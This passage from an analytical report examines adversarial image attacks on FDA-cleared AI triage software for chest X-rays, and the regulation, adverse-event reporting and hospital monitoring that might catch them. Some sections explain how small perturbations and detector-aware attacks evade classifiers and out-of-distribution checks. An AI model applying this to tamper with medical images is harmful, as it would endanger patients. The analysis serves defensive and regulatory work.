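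Elsewhere in the guidance, the FDA seems to have conventional software in mind. It says that changing an algorithm is unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's structure and connections stay the same. That is doubtful for a classifier, because retraining can change which adversarial images fool it.

The public record shows little of what companies do. SmartChest's summary mentions cybersecurity only in the title of an FDA guidance that the manufacturer followed. The full submission is confidential and may contain much more, but a hospital could not learn from the summary whether anybody had tried to fool the classifier.

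### The draft guidance on AI

The FDA addressed the problem more directly in January 2025, in the draft guidance that also describes reader studies. The guidance lists seven AI risks that cyberattacks could affect. One is "model evasion," which covers adversarial images. Others include model stealing and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data.

The FDA suggests addressing this threat with adversarial training and strict checks that inputs fit expected patterns. It warns that adversarial training may reduce accuracy and asks manufacturers to explain how they handle the trade-off. Input checks are unlikely to help much against a faint perturbation. For example, SmartChest returns "not processed" for side views and for patients outside its age range, but an altered frontal X-ray of an adult would pass both checks.

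The draft also calls for manufacturers to explain why their security testing is appropriate for the model's risks. The minimum is fuzz testing and penetration testing, which a manufacturer could complete without running the kind of attack the draft describes. Separately, for performance testing, the draft recommends assessing robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data." That could include deliberate changes, especially since the agency's cybersecurity guidance treats the exploitation of known vulnerabilities as foreseeable, but a manufacturer could just as easily take it to mean a new scanner or a blurry image.

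The document was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had made finalizing it one of its top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The final version could add adversarial testing to the minimum, but it would still be a recommendation.

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which develops standards for medical devices, published a report called CR515, *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices*. According to its scope statement, the report covers threats that arise from data collection through design, deployment, use and maintenance. A manufacturer could use it to add machine learning threats to a threat model that would otherwise cover mostly passwords, networks and software components. The FDA added the report to its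 list of recognized standards from February 19, 2026, as Arnett reported for the trade magazine 24x7. Recognition makes the report easier to cite in a submission but does not oblige anyone to follow it.

FDA reviewers may already be asking for more than the guidance spells out. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* a "dramatic increase" in the agency's security questions about AI devices since the draft and CR515 appeared, on topics such as data management, data poisoning and access to personal data. The firm advises companies on submissions for such devices, so it sees the questions first-hand but also has a commercial reason to stress them.

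### What adversarial testing could add

A manufacturer could test its classifier against attack without new patients or new images. Qure.ai, for example, already had 190 X-rays on which its software had correctly flagged a pneumothorax. It could run the 20-step attack used by Finlayson and colleagues on each of them, allowing changes of 1 grey level per pixel, then 2, then 4, and count how many the software still flagged. Each round would take 3,800 gradient calculations. A single pass through the 9,560 images used to train SmartChest would have taken more than twice as many.

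Suppose only 12 of the 190 flags survived a change of 2 grey levels. The manufacturer would know that the classifier was fragile and roughly how small a change an attacker needed. It could compare a retrained version with the old one, or decide to protect the connection to the PACS more carefully. Attacking the 397 healthy X-rays that the software had correctly not flagged would show how easily someone could flood the worklist with false flags.

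If all 190 flags survived, the manufacturer could apply the sampling bound again and be 95% confident that this attack, at this strength, would succeed on no more than about 1.6% of similar X-rays, but a different attack might still succeed on all of them.

A weak attack can also make a fragile classifier look safe, as probably happened with the older attacks in Pal and colleagues' tests. A manufacturer that ran only a weak attack could truthfully report that its product had passed. Someone therefore has to check that the attack was strong enough, for example by running it for more steps, restarting it from different points and confirming that it succeeds when the cap is large. Independent testers would help, because a manufacturer that wants a good result has little reason to look for a stronger attack.

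### What a certificate covers

Certified robustness avoids this problem by proving that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer on a particular image. In one common method, randomized smoothing, the software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the majority answer. A small change to the image shifts the collection of noisy copies only slightly, so it overlaps heavily with the original collection and a large majority can't become a minority.

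For a classifier with two possible answers, if the noise has a standard deviation of σ and a share p of the noisy copies get the majority answer, the answer cannot change under any perturbation smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts the share p into a number of standard deviations, which is 2.33 when p is 99%. R measures the size of the whole perturbation as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The software estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

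Suppose the noise is a quarter of the brightness range and 99% of the copies agree. The certificate covers perturbations up to 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. An attack that changes each of a million pixels by 2 grey levels out of 255 has a size of

(2/255) × √1,000,000 ≈ 7.8

An attack that changes each pixel by 2 grey levels is about 13 times too large for the certificate, which would allow a uniform change of only about a seventh of a grey level per pixel. Many image networks shrink their input to 224 by 224 pixels, and at that resolution the same attack measures about 1.8, still three times the limit. Stronger noise would extend the guarantee, but it also hides fine detail, which can include the very thin edge of a small pneumothorax.

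The guarantee also covers only the kind of change it defines. A visible patch or a diffusion attack can easily exceed the limit, and a certificate doesn't protect against someone removing a tumor from the scan. It doesn't show that the original answer was correct either. If the classifier misses a pneumothorax on the unaltered X-ray, the certificate guarantees only that the classifier will still miss it after small changes.

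### Whether the FDA should require it

One reason to require adversarial testing before sale is that hospitals don't have the model's parameters, so nobody but the manufacturer is likely to test it as well. The FDA acknowledges in its cybersecurity guidance that security problems may be harder to fix once a device is on the market. Mitra and colleagues make a similar argument in their study of AI devices and want manufacturers to address security during design. *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis* (2026), a discussion paper from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, includes machine learning among the technologies that bring new security risks to devices, which could harm patients if manufacturers don't address them.

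The FDA says manufacturers should assume that an adversary on the network can alter data, so it is odd not to ask how their classifiers respond to altered data.

However, the result may be too predictable to be useful, because most classifiers without special defenses will probably fail a strong attack. There is also no agreed pass mark. In a 510(k), the natural benchmark is the predicate, so a new product that fails as badly as its predicate could be called equivalent. If the FDA published a fixed list of attacks instead, manufacturers might train their classifiers to resist those attacks and remain vulnerable to others.

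A pass mark could also harm patients. If adversarial training reduced the example device's sensitivity from 90% to 88%, the device would miss four more cases of pneumothorax every month. In return, patients would get protection against an attack that may never come, and adversarial training provided only weak protection in Pal and colleagues' experiments. This looks like a bad trade for triage software. Signing images at the scanner would probably do more good, since it protects against any later alteration, including the removal of a tumor, and does not affect the classifier's accuracy.

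These objections are much stronger against a pass mark than against a requirement to run the test and report the result. Testing costs little and does not make the classifier any less accurate. The FDA could ask every manufacturer to report the smallest change that defeats its classifier on, say, half of the test images, along with the attacks used. It could require resistance to those attacks only where software affects a payment or a patient's care without a person checking the image. The detailed results could stay confidential so that they don't help attackers. For the example device, a result of 1 grey level wouldn't have to block clearance, but it would give the manufacturer a reason to take an unexplained cluster of misses seriously.

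## Adverse-event reports: what must be reported and what the records show

Once the example device is on sale, its manufacturer no longer chooses which images the device analyzes and depends largely on hospitals to report what goes wrong. Part 803 of the FDA's regulations determines which problems must be reported to the agency as adverse events. The FDA publishes these reports, with confidential details removed, in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database.

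### Who has to report, and how fast

Reporting duties depend on who learns of a problem and how serious it is. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* page lists them for manufacturers, importers and "user facilities," which include hospitals and outpatient imaging centers but not physicians' offices.

| | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA, 30 days | To the FDA, 30 days | To the FDA, 30 days, if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
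| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer, 30 days | To the FDA and the manufacturer, 30 days | To the manufacturer only, 30 days, on the same condition |
| Hospital | To the FDA and the manufacturer, 10 working days | To the manufacturer, 10 working days | No duty |

For an attack on triage software, the most important case is a malfunction that harms no one. If the software misses a pneumothorax and a radiologist finds it two hours later with the patient unharmed, the hospital doesn't have to tell anyone, though it can send a voluntary report through MedWatch, the FDA's safety reporting program. The manufacturer must report some malfunctions, but only those it knows about.

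Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a manufacturer becomes aware of a reportable event as soon as any of its employees does. If a radiologist complains about such an event to an engineer installing an update, the manufacturer's 30-day reporting period starts then. The manufacturer has only five working days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has made a written request for faster reports. A manager or safety officer can discover the need for such action through a trend analysis, so a pattern across many complaints can trigger the five-day deadline.

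Since August 2018, the FDA has also let eligible manufacturers report malfunctions in quarterly summaries instead of one by one. One obvious reason is volume, since the FDA receives hundreds of thousands of reports a year on devices of all kinds, and a substantial fraction are about malfunctions. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 552 of 903 AI devices as eligible for summary reporting. A summary groups similar events, so an unusual miss could appear on the same line as a dozen ordinary ones, and the FDA might not see it until after the quarter ends.

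### When a missed pneumothorax counts

A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. A collapsed lung that gets worse while the X-ray waits in the queue, so that the patient needs emergency treatment, would probably qualify. It is enough that the software may have been a factor, even if it wasn't the main cause.

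In such a case, the 90% sensitivity on the label doesn't excuse the manufacturer from reporting. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) explains that a device can contribute to a serious injury while working properly, and that harm the label warned about is still reportable. The guidance also covers diagnostic devices that contribute to an injury indirectly, as triage software usually would.

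Most misses wouldn't harm anyone that badly, so whether they must be reported depends on whether the device malfunctioned. The regulation defines a malfunction as a device's failure "to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended," and the specifications include every claim on the label. One more miss doesn't contradict the example device's claim of 90% sensitivity.

Enough extra missed cases would push a device's sensitivity below the figure its manufacturer reported. If an attacker hid 60 cases a year at one hospital, the device's sensitivity there would fall from 90% to about 88%. But someone would have to measure the drop, and the manufacturer could still dispute it, because 88% may be within the uncertainty of its own test. A company that measured 90% sensitivity on 200 diseased scans could only be confident that the true figure was between about 85% and 94%.

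The second half of the definition supports a stricter reading. Software that overlooks an obvious collapsed lung is arguably not performing as intended, however well it performs on average. Under the FDA's guidance, a malfunction is reportable if it stops the device from performing its essential function and compromises its diagnostic effectiveness in a way that could contribute to a death or serious injury. Manufacturers should presume that a malfunction will happen again. Even if a clinician stepped in before the patient was harmed, the malfunction is still reportable if it might harm the next patient.

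Under this reading, the manufacturer would have to file up to 240 reports a year from a single hospital about a device that works as the FDA cleared it to. The agency probably doesn't want this, and the small number of reports in MAUDE suggests that manufacturers don't read the rule this way.

Under an exception for medical judgment, nobody has to report an event if a qualified person, such as a physician, nurse, risk manager or biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude that the device didn't contribute to the injury, or that a repeat of the malfunction would be unlikely to cause one. A company that makes triage software can easily argue that the radiologist reads every image anyway, so a patient whose X-ray gets no flag is no worse off than a patient in a hospital without the software. The argument is weaker if radiologists have come to rely on the flags and leave unflagged images until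 later. The company must keep a record of its reasoning, which an FDA inspector can ask to see.

If the manufacturer did find out that someone had altered the image, it might say that the software had processed its input correctly and that the hospital's network was at fault. The regulation's list of ways in which a device can contribute to harm includes "improper or inadequate design" and user error, but not a third party tampering with the input. The list isn't exhaustive, though, and a classifier that reverses its answer after a change of two grey levels could well count as inadequately designed. The manufacturer would be unwise not to report the event if a patient had been seriously injured, but it is much less clear whether it would have to report tampering that injured no one.

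Under the guidance, manufacturers should investigate reportable events that they learn about from scientific articles. But if researchers exposed an unexploited weakness by fooling the example device with stored X-rays in a laboratory, there would be no patient and probably no reportable event. The discovery would fall under the separate duty to handle security vulnerabilities.

### Following one altered X-ray

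Suppose an attacker alters one chest X-ray so that the example device no longer flags the pneumothorax. The X-ray keeps its ordinary place in the queue, and a radiologist opens it three hours later. The collapsed lung is still visible, and the radiologist's first job is to phone the ward. They might later wonder why no alert came, but they might not, because the software also sends no alert for the 8,820 healthy patients it correctly leaves unflagged each month.

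Even a radiologist who wonders whether the software failed has other possible explanations, such as a staff shortage that night or an alert sent to a phone that nobody was carrying. Detection software is even less likely to be blamed, because a radiologist who overlooks a nodule that the software also missed has made a mistake too, and may be reluctant to record it.

If the radiologist blames the software but the patient was unharmed, someone at the hospital has to decide whether to file a report that the law doesn't require. If a complaint reaches the manufacturer, its staff have to decide whether one miss by a device with 90% sensitivity is a malfunction.

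Suppose they decide that it is. The eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* makes the manufacturer responsible for investigating each event and evaluating its cause. Because the example device has a locked model, the manufacturer can easily test for tampering by asking the hospital for the archived X-ray and running the software on it again. If the attacker changed the image on its way from the archive to the software, the archived copy is clean and the software will now flag it. The investigator would then know that the software had originally received a different image, provided nobody had updated the software or changed its settings since.

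If the attacker changed the X-ray before it reached the archive, running the AI again on the archived copy produces the same miss. This looks like an ordinary error to the investigator, who would probably close the file. Only a comparison with the scanner's own copy, if the scanner still had one, would reveal the change.

The manufacturer must also enter codes for the event, the method of evaluation, the result and the conclusion, according to the eCFR. In their study of recalls, Ren and colleagues used the 27 broadest categories of an international coding scheme, including problems with the device's output, computer software problems, usage problems and "insufficient information." A missed finding caused by manipulation could go under any of these. Anyone searching the database for attacks would therefore have to read the free-text descriptions, which would mention an attack only if the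 writer had suspected one.

### How many reports sixty attacks would produce

Nobody has measured how often an altered image would get through each of these steps. The chances below are assumptions meant to show how the steps combine.

An attacker hides 60 pneumothoraces a year from the example device, or five a month. Someone notices that the software failed in 30% of these cases, blames the software in 20% of the cases noticed, and files a report in 10% of the cases where they blame it:

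60 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.36 reports a year

At this rate the FDA would receive about one report every 33 months. The three chances multiply, so doubling each one gives eight times as many reports. The last two rows below treat the 60 cases as independent.

| | Assumed chances | Each chance doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 30% | 60% |
| Attributed to the software | 20% | 40% |
| Reported | 10% | 20% |
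| Expected reports a year | 0.36 | 2.9 |
| Chance of at least one report in a year | 30% | 95% |
| Chance of two or more | 5% | 79% |

More vigilant staff would send the FDA more reports about attacks, as the right-hand column shows, but they would also send more about ordinary misses. The example device produces about 240 ordinary misses a year, and these pass through the same steps. They would generate 1.4 reports a year with the first set of chances and 11.5 with the doubled chances. In both cases, four out of five reports would concern misses that nobody caused on purpose, so the reports about attacks would be no easier to pick out.

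This assumes that a manipulated miss is as noticeable as an ordinary one. An attacker who hid large, obvious pneumothoraces might get caught sooner, because radiologists would expect the software to find them. Borderline cases need the smallest changes to the image, and an attacker who kept to those would be harder to catch than the table suggests. If the attacker also removed the disease from the image, as Mirsky and colleagues did with lung tumors, the first chance would be close to zero.

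The assumed 10% reporting rate could be too low. TechTarget cites data from the federal Office of Inspector General showing that about half of patient safety events and harms go unreported. But a hidden pneumothorax will often cause only a delay, which people have less reason to report than an injury. A report to the hospital's own safety team may also never reach the manufacturer or the FDA.

Of the three steps, reporting has the most room for improvement under these assumptions. If staff reported every case they blamed on the software and nothing else changed, there would be 3.6 reports a year, compared with 1.2 if they instead noticed every hidden case. Even 3.6 is a small number for 60 attacks, because most cases would drop out at the first two steps.

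### What MAUDE holds on AI devices

Several teams have searched the database for AI devices and found few reports. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) used submission numbers to look up adverse events in November 2024 for the 691 devices on the FDA's AI list as of July 2023. They found 489 events (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death), which involved only 36 of the devices.

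No adverse events are on record for 95% of devices, mostly because people don't report ordinary errors and the rules largely don't require them to. The example device gives 1,000 wrong answers a month even when it performs as specified, so a lack of reports can't mean that a device made no mistakes. If manipulation caused a device to miss a finding and the miss looked like an ordinary error, it would go unreported for the same reason.

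*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Almost two-thirds of the reports concerned two non-imaging product types, a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a home blood glucose monitor (275). The paper's text states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but the four largest product codes in its table add up to only 82%. The third-largest code, with 101 reports, belongs to HeartFlow's heart imaging software. Only two reports fall under QAS, the code for radiology triage software.

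The reports also lack details that would help an investigator recognize an attack, such as whether a run of misses came from one hospital in one week. Babic and colleagues found that the event's location was missing from all 943 reports and its date from 298 (32%). Across medical devices in general, about 22% of reports lacked a date. The regulations also bar the FDA from revealing which hospital made a report, with a few exceptions such as telling the manufacturer. An outside researcher therefore couldn't see that five reports came from the same place, although the FDA or the manufacturer might.

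Some entries are in the wrong category. Babic's team found two reports under "death", both for the glucose monitor, and neither description gave any sign that the device was involved. In one, a woman had called the company to say that her husband had died, and his death turned out to be unrelated. The team also describes a heart-imaging case in which a patient received a negative result from a HeartFlow analysis in January 2019 and later had serious chest pain and another CT scan. Doubts about a negative result may often arise from the patient's symptoms, long after anyone would think to check the original image for tampering.

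Reading the descriptions closely does not always show whether AI contributed to a problem. Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports closely for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They judged that AI might have contributed to the reported problem in 108 (25%), while another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

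Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, classified 266 reports filed between 2015 and October 2021. They attributed 93% to the device and 7% to how people used it, though use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm. Problems with the device's input data contributed to 82% of the events. An adversarial image is also an input problem, so a report about one could easily go unnoticed among reports of poor data.

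Neither these four studies nor Ren and colleagues report a case of deliberate manipulation. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the researchers weren't looking for attacks and could not have recognized one that a hospital had reported as an ordinary miss.

### Recalls that no report preceded

Judging by the recall data, manufacturers and the FDA often discover serious faults by means other than adverse-event reports, so the reports matter less than they otherwise would.

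Lin and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices, 113 times in total. One device alone accounted for 27 recalls. Software problems caused 85 of the 113 recalls (75%), and the published examples include images that could appear flipped and a program that might bring up another patient's scan for comparison. None of the examples mentions deliberate manipulation. The closest is a device recalled for low sensitivity, which had delayed diagnosis and treatment. That case shows that a tendency to miss disease can lead to a recall, and an attack on the example device would look much the same from outside.

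Of the 40 recalled devices, 26 had no adverse event in MAUDE. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 903 devices, which the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43, typically about 15 months after authorization, and 29 of those had no report in MAUDE. The team also searched the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries, and 22 of the recalled devices appeared in neither source. The two samples overlap heavily, so the second result adds little independent evidence. The researchers may also have failed to match some reports to the right device. Still, manufacturers presumably found many of these faults through their own checks, or through complaints they didn't have to report.

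In Lin's data, 39% of the devices with an adverse event were recalled, compared with 4% of the rest. This difference doesn't establish that the reports led to the recalls. Some of the reports may exist because of the recall, since under the FDA's guidance a malfunction becomes reportable if it leads the manufacturer to take certain corrective actions.

Vague reports may deserve more attention than they get. In Ren's data, manufacturers had recalled nine of the 18 devices with a problem coded as "insufficient information," compared with 34 of the other 885. After adjusting for other factors, the team estimated that the recall rate for these devices was about three times the rate for the others, with a plausible range from slightly below that rate to almost 13 times it. They suggest that such reports can involve serious malfunctions that nobody described properly. A missed finding caused by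 manipulation might well be coded this way, since the investigator may be unable to find anything wrong.

Ren's figures also suggest how rarely products like the example device are recalled. Manufacturers had recalled 14 of 664 software-only devices (2%), compared with 29 of 239 devices that combine software with hardware (12%). Software may be safer, but its failures may also be harder to notice. A cracked handle or a dead battery is obvious, whereas an X-ray that should have been flagged looks like any other unflagged X-ray.

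### What reporting is good for

Reporting has advantages over the alternatives. It costs very little because it relies on people already at work and on complaint files manufacturers must keep anyway. It covers the whole country, including small hospitals that would never set up their own checks on the software. It also combines complaints from many hospitals, which could expose an attack that no single hospital would recognize.

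Suppose 50 hospitals use the example device, and someone attacks all of them with a universal perturbation, which works on any image. Under the same assumptions, each hospital would produce 1.4 ordinary reports a year and 0.36 extra ones. The manufacturer would receive about 90 reports a year instead of 72. Chance alone makes a yearly total of that size vary by eight or nine, so a rise of 18 would be suspicious but not conclusive.

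If the attacker hid the same number of cases in a single month, reports for that month would rise from six to about 24. Any competent safety team would notice the increase, and a trend analysis that showed it could trigger the five-day deadline. Adverse-event reports are therefore a reasonable defense against a large, sudden attack but a poor one against an attack spread over time.

Hospitals can now also report AI problems to ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety. ECRI has extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI in patient care. This includes AI used in radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*. ECRI has asked hospitals and clinicians across the country to contribute reports, and says it will investigate them as well as collect them.

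The network could fill the most obvious gap in the FDA's rules, which don't require hospitals to report malfunctions that harm nobody. Those malfunctions are the events most likely to contain early signs of an attack on triage software. If the software fails to flag a pneumothorax but a radiologist finds it in time, that is a near miss, and ECRI wants it reported even if the manufacturer could argue that the device was within its specification.

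But participation is voluntary, and the network can do little about the steps that come before a report. ECRI surveyed 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Nearly a third had come across an AI output in the past year that they thought was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an error that had reached a patient or affected care. A single product like the example device would give 12,000 wrong answers in a year. Some respondents may work in places that use little AI, but most errors probably never reach the people whose job is to collect them.

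The network would be more useful against manipulation if ECRI also asked hospitals whether the software gives the same answer when they rerun the archived image. A hospital could check this in minutes without knowing anything about adversarial images. If the answer had changed but the software hadn't, there would be good reason to find out what input the software received the first time.

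## Monitoring performance and screening images in hospitals

Hospital staff can check the software routinely in two ways, rather than waiting for a radiologist to notice a miss and complain. Output monitoring compares the software's answers with the patients' diagnoses, so it can count misses that nobody reported. Input monitoring checks the images themselves for anything unusual. It needs no diagnosis, so in principle it could give a warning before a patient is harmed.

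Most people who monitor imaging AI in hospitals are looking for drift, a change in a model's performance because patients, scanners or clinical practice have changed. An attack can also lower performance, but it has to be fairly large for the same tools to detect it.

### Sensitivity on a control chart

The example device flags 180 of the 200 pneumothoraces in an average month, but chance alone makes that number go up and down. The standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

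√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 percentage points.

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, helps staff decide when to investigate a drop in sensitivity. They plot each month's sensitivity and act if it crosses a limit, usually three standard errors from the expected value. For the example device, the lower limit is about 83.6%, so 33 or more misses in a month would trigger an alarm. If nothing has changed, chance alone would produce that many misses in a month about once in 29 years.

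Suppose an attacker alters five of the 200 diseased X-rays, picked at random, and the software misses all five. It still flags 90% of the other 195, or 175.5 on average, so expected sensitivity falls from 90% to 87.75%. If the attacker alters 40 and the software misses them all, expected sensitivity falls to 72%.

| Diseased X-rays altered in a month | Expected sensitivity | Fall, in standard errors | Chance of an alarm that month |
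|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 87.75% | 1.1 | 3% |
| 14 | 83.7% | 3.0 | 50% |
| 40 | 72% | 8.5 | 100% |

If the attacker altered five X-rays a month, the hospital would wait 30 months on average for an alarm, and about 150 X-rays would have been altered by then. At 40 a month, an alarm is certain because the misses the attacker causes exceed the limit even if the software reads every other X-ray correctly.

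A cumulative sum chart is better at finding small, persistent changes. Each month, staff add the number of misses above 22 to a running total, or subtract the number below 22, but never let the total fall below zero. An alarm sounds when the total passes 21. An ordinary month has 20 misses, so the total mostly stays near zero and false alarms occur only once every few decades. With five altered X-rays a month, the average rises to 24.5 misses and the total grows by about 2.5 a month, so the alarm would sound after nine or ten months. Both charts would very probably fail to detect an attack that stopped after three months.

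Neither chart can reveal an attack on a single patient, since one extra miss moves monthly sensitivity by about a fifth of a standard error. When an alarm does come, staff learn only that sensitivity has fallen, so they would reasonably suspect a new scanner or a change in the patients before suspecting an attack.

To use the charts, the hospital also needs to know the AI's normal performance. The figure on the label comes from other patients, so the hospital would need its own baseline. A year of results would cover 2,400 pneumothoraces and give a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, which is precise enough. But if the attack was already under way that year, the hospital would record the AI's performance under attack as normal.

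### Small hospitals and pooled data

A hospital with a tenth of the example device's workload sees 20 pneumothoraces a month, so its monthly sensitivity estimate has a standard error of 6.7 points. Forcing one miss a month there lowers expected sensitivity by 4.5 points, which is well within ordinary variation.

Pooling data from many hospitals reduces chance variation, but it helps only if the attack is widespread. Fifty hospitals the size of the example would together have 10,000 cases a month and a standard error of 0.3 points. If an attacker forced five misses at each hospital, pooled sensitivity would fall by 7.5 standard errors, and analysts would see the drop in the first month. Five forced misses at only one hospital would lower pooled sensitivity by less than 0.05 points.

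Analysts can also keep a separate chart for each hospital. But if each chart gives a false alarm once every 29 years on average, 50 charts together will give one about every seven months.

### Waiting for the diagnosis

Calculating sensitivity requires knowing which patients had the disease. For pneumothorax, hospitals usually find out quickly, because a radiologist reads the X-ray within hours or days. For screening mammography, it can take much longer. If the software and the radiologist both miss a woman's cancer, she may not find out until her next screening, a year or two later, or until she feels a lump. If diagnoses arrive a year late, the cumulative chart raises its alarm 22 months after the attack began, instead of ten.

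Even for pneumothorax, someone has to convert thousands of written reports into yes-or-no labels. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry called Assess-AI that automates this step. According to ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*, a large language model extracts a label from each de-identified radiology report, and the registry measures how often the imaging software's output agrees with it. This makes monitoring affordable, but when the disease is rare, even a low rate of labeling errors can make the result unreliable.

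Suppose the language model wrongly finds a pneumothorax in 1% of healthy patients' reports (an invented rate). On the example device's workload, this creates 98 false cases. The software correctly left about 88 of them unflagged, but these now count as misses alongside the 20 real ones, and measured sensitivity drops to about 64%. Even if the hospital accepted the lower figure as its baseline, the monthly count of misses would typically vary by about 10 instead of 4, so five altered X-rays would shift it by less than half its usual variation.

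The radiologist's report is also a weaker check if the radiologist relied on the software. Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, raised this problem at a conference in November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He argued that a hospital can require a clinician to look at every image, but that a brief glance does not show how often reviewers catch serious errors. Comparing the report with the software's output fails if an attacker removes the disease from the image, as Mirsky and colleagues did, because the two will agree.

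### Checking images without a diagnosis

Input monitoring avoids the wait. A hospital can track the brightness of its images, the mix of scanners and the software's scores, and compare this month with a reference period. One common drift measure, the population stability index, sorts a quantity into bins and computes

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of this month's images in bin i and qᵢ is the share in the reference period. The index is zero if nothing has changed, and analysts often treat anything below 0.1 as stable.

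The example device normally flags 11.6% of its X-rays. If a new scanner raised that share to 25%, the index, calculated with two bins (flagged and unflagged), would be about 0.12, and someone should investigate. Five altered X-rays lower the share to 11.555%, which gives an index of 0.000002.

Counting flags works little better. The monthly total of 1,160 varies by about 30 through chance, so even 40 altered X-rays, which remove 36 flags on average, would barely stand out. If an attacker added 150 false flags to the worklist, the increase would be five times the normal variation, but the radiologists would probably complain before anyone checked the monthly total.

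These measures describe a month of images together. Out-of-distribution detection instead asks whether a single image resembles the ones used to develop the model. A simple detector would compare pixel values, but a change of two grey levels hardly affects those. More capable detectors use the numbers that the network computes internally, in one of its last layers, just before it gives an answer. Call that list of numbers z. From clean images, the developer calculates the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The detector then computes the Mahalanobis distance D, where

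D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

and raises an alarm if D is too large. An X-ray of a knee would give a large distance in a chest X-ray product. An adversarial X-ray might as well, because the attack has pushed the internal numbers toward "healthy" by an unnatural route.

The FDA is developing tools to monitor performance and to screen images. Its *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes three research projects. One is on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, another is on monitoring data drift and model performance, and the third is on federated evaluation, in which several hospitals evaluate a model on their own patients' data. The agency says it is doing this work because of changing patients, changing equipment and unfamiliar data. It does not mention deliberately altered images.

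Other government research has similar aims. Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools* describes PRECISE-AI, a program at the federal health research agency ARPA-H meant to address the lack of automatic ways to monitor and maintain clinical AI as it degrades. The FDA is also working with academics on the reliability of such devices before and after deployment, according to the University of Maryland's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

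### A hundred false alarms for five real ones

Suppose a hospital had a detector that caught 99% of altered images and wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine ones. In a month with five altered X-rays among the example device's 10,000, the detector would raise about 5 true alarms and 100 false ones. If each alarm took 15 minutes to check, the hospital would spend about 26 hours that month checking them.

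Five altered images a month would be a high rate of attack. If one image in 100,000 were altered, or one every ten months at this hospital, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. Staff would spend 250 hours finding a single attack, and they would be unlikely to still be checking carefully by the 900th alarm.

For false alarms not to outnumber true ones at that rate, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one genuine image in 100,000. To be 95% confident that it meets this limit, its developer would need to test it on about 300,000 genuine images without a single false alarm, according to the statistical "rule of three" for tests with no failures.

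The hospital can improve these odds by using the detector only on X-rays where the radiologist found a pneumothorax and the software did not. In a month with five altered X-rays, there would be about 25 such X-rays, and the detector would raise roughly 5 true alarms and 0.2 false ones. The false alarm rate might be higher for these X-rays, since many are borderline. By then, though, the radiologist has already found the disease, so the check can expose an attacker but can't prevent the patient's delay.

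### Attackers who know about the detector

These figures may not apply to an attacker who knows how the detector works, because that attacker can design the image to get past it as well.

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, tested this on five published defenses. Two included a detector that looked for unusual internal numbers. MGM fits one bell-shaped distribution to clean images, while GMM fits one for each category and adds adversarial training. The others tried to make the classifier itself harder to fool, by averaging several models (the ensemble), by building in a network that removes noise (the denoiser), or by adding layers of a mathematical function thought to resist attack (RBF). The team first repeated the attacks from the original papers and then tried attacks designed around each defense. These are the accuracies:

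| Defense and images | Clean images | Attack, no defense | Original attack, with defense | Informed attack, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM, chest X-rays | 95.2% | 0% | 90.4% | 4% |
| GMM, chest X-rays | 79.5% | 0% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| GMM, retinal scans | 99% | 0% | 52.1% | 14.1% |
| Ensemble, lung CT | 84.7% | 0% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Denoiser, chest X-rays | 85.5% | 30.1% | 43.2% | 3% |
| RBF, chest X-rays | 84.6% | 62.3% | 50% | 22.9% |

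MGM looked excellent until the attacker took it into account. Its formula made the attack's calculations unstable, so the team replaced it with something cruder, the squared distance from the center of the clean images:

‖z − μ‖²

They then searched for a perturbation that changed the classifier's output while keeping this distance small. The resulting images also passed the real detector. At the setting used in these tests, MGM also wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, which would be 500 a month for the example device.

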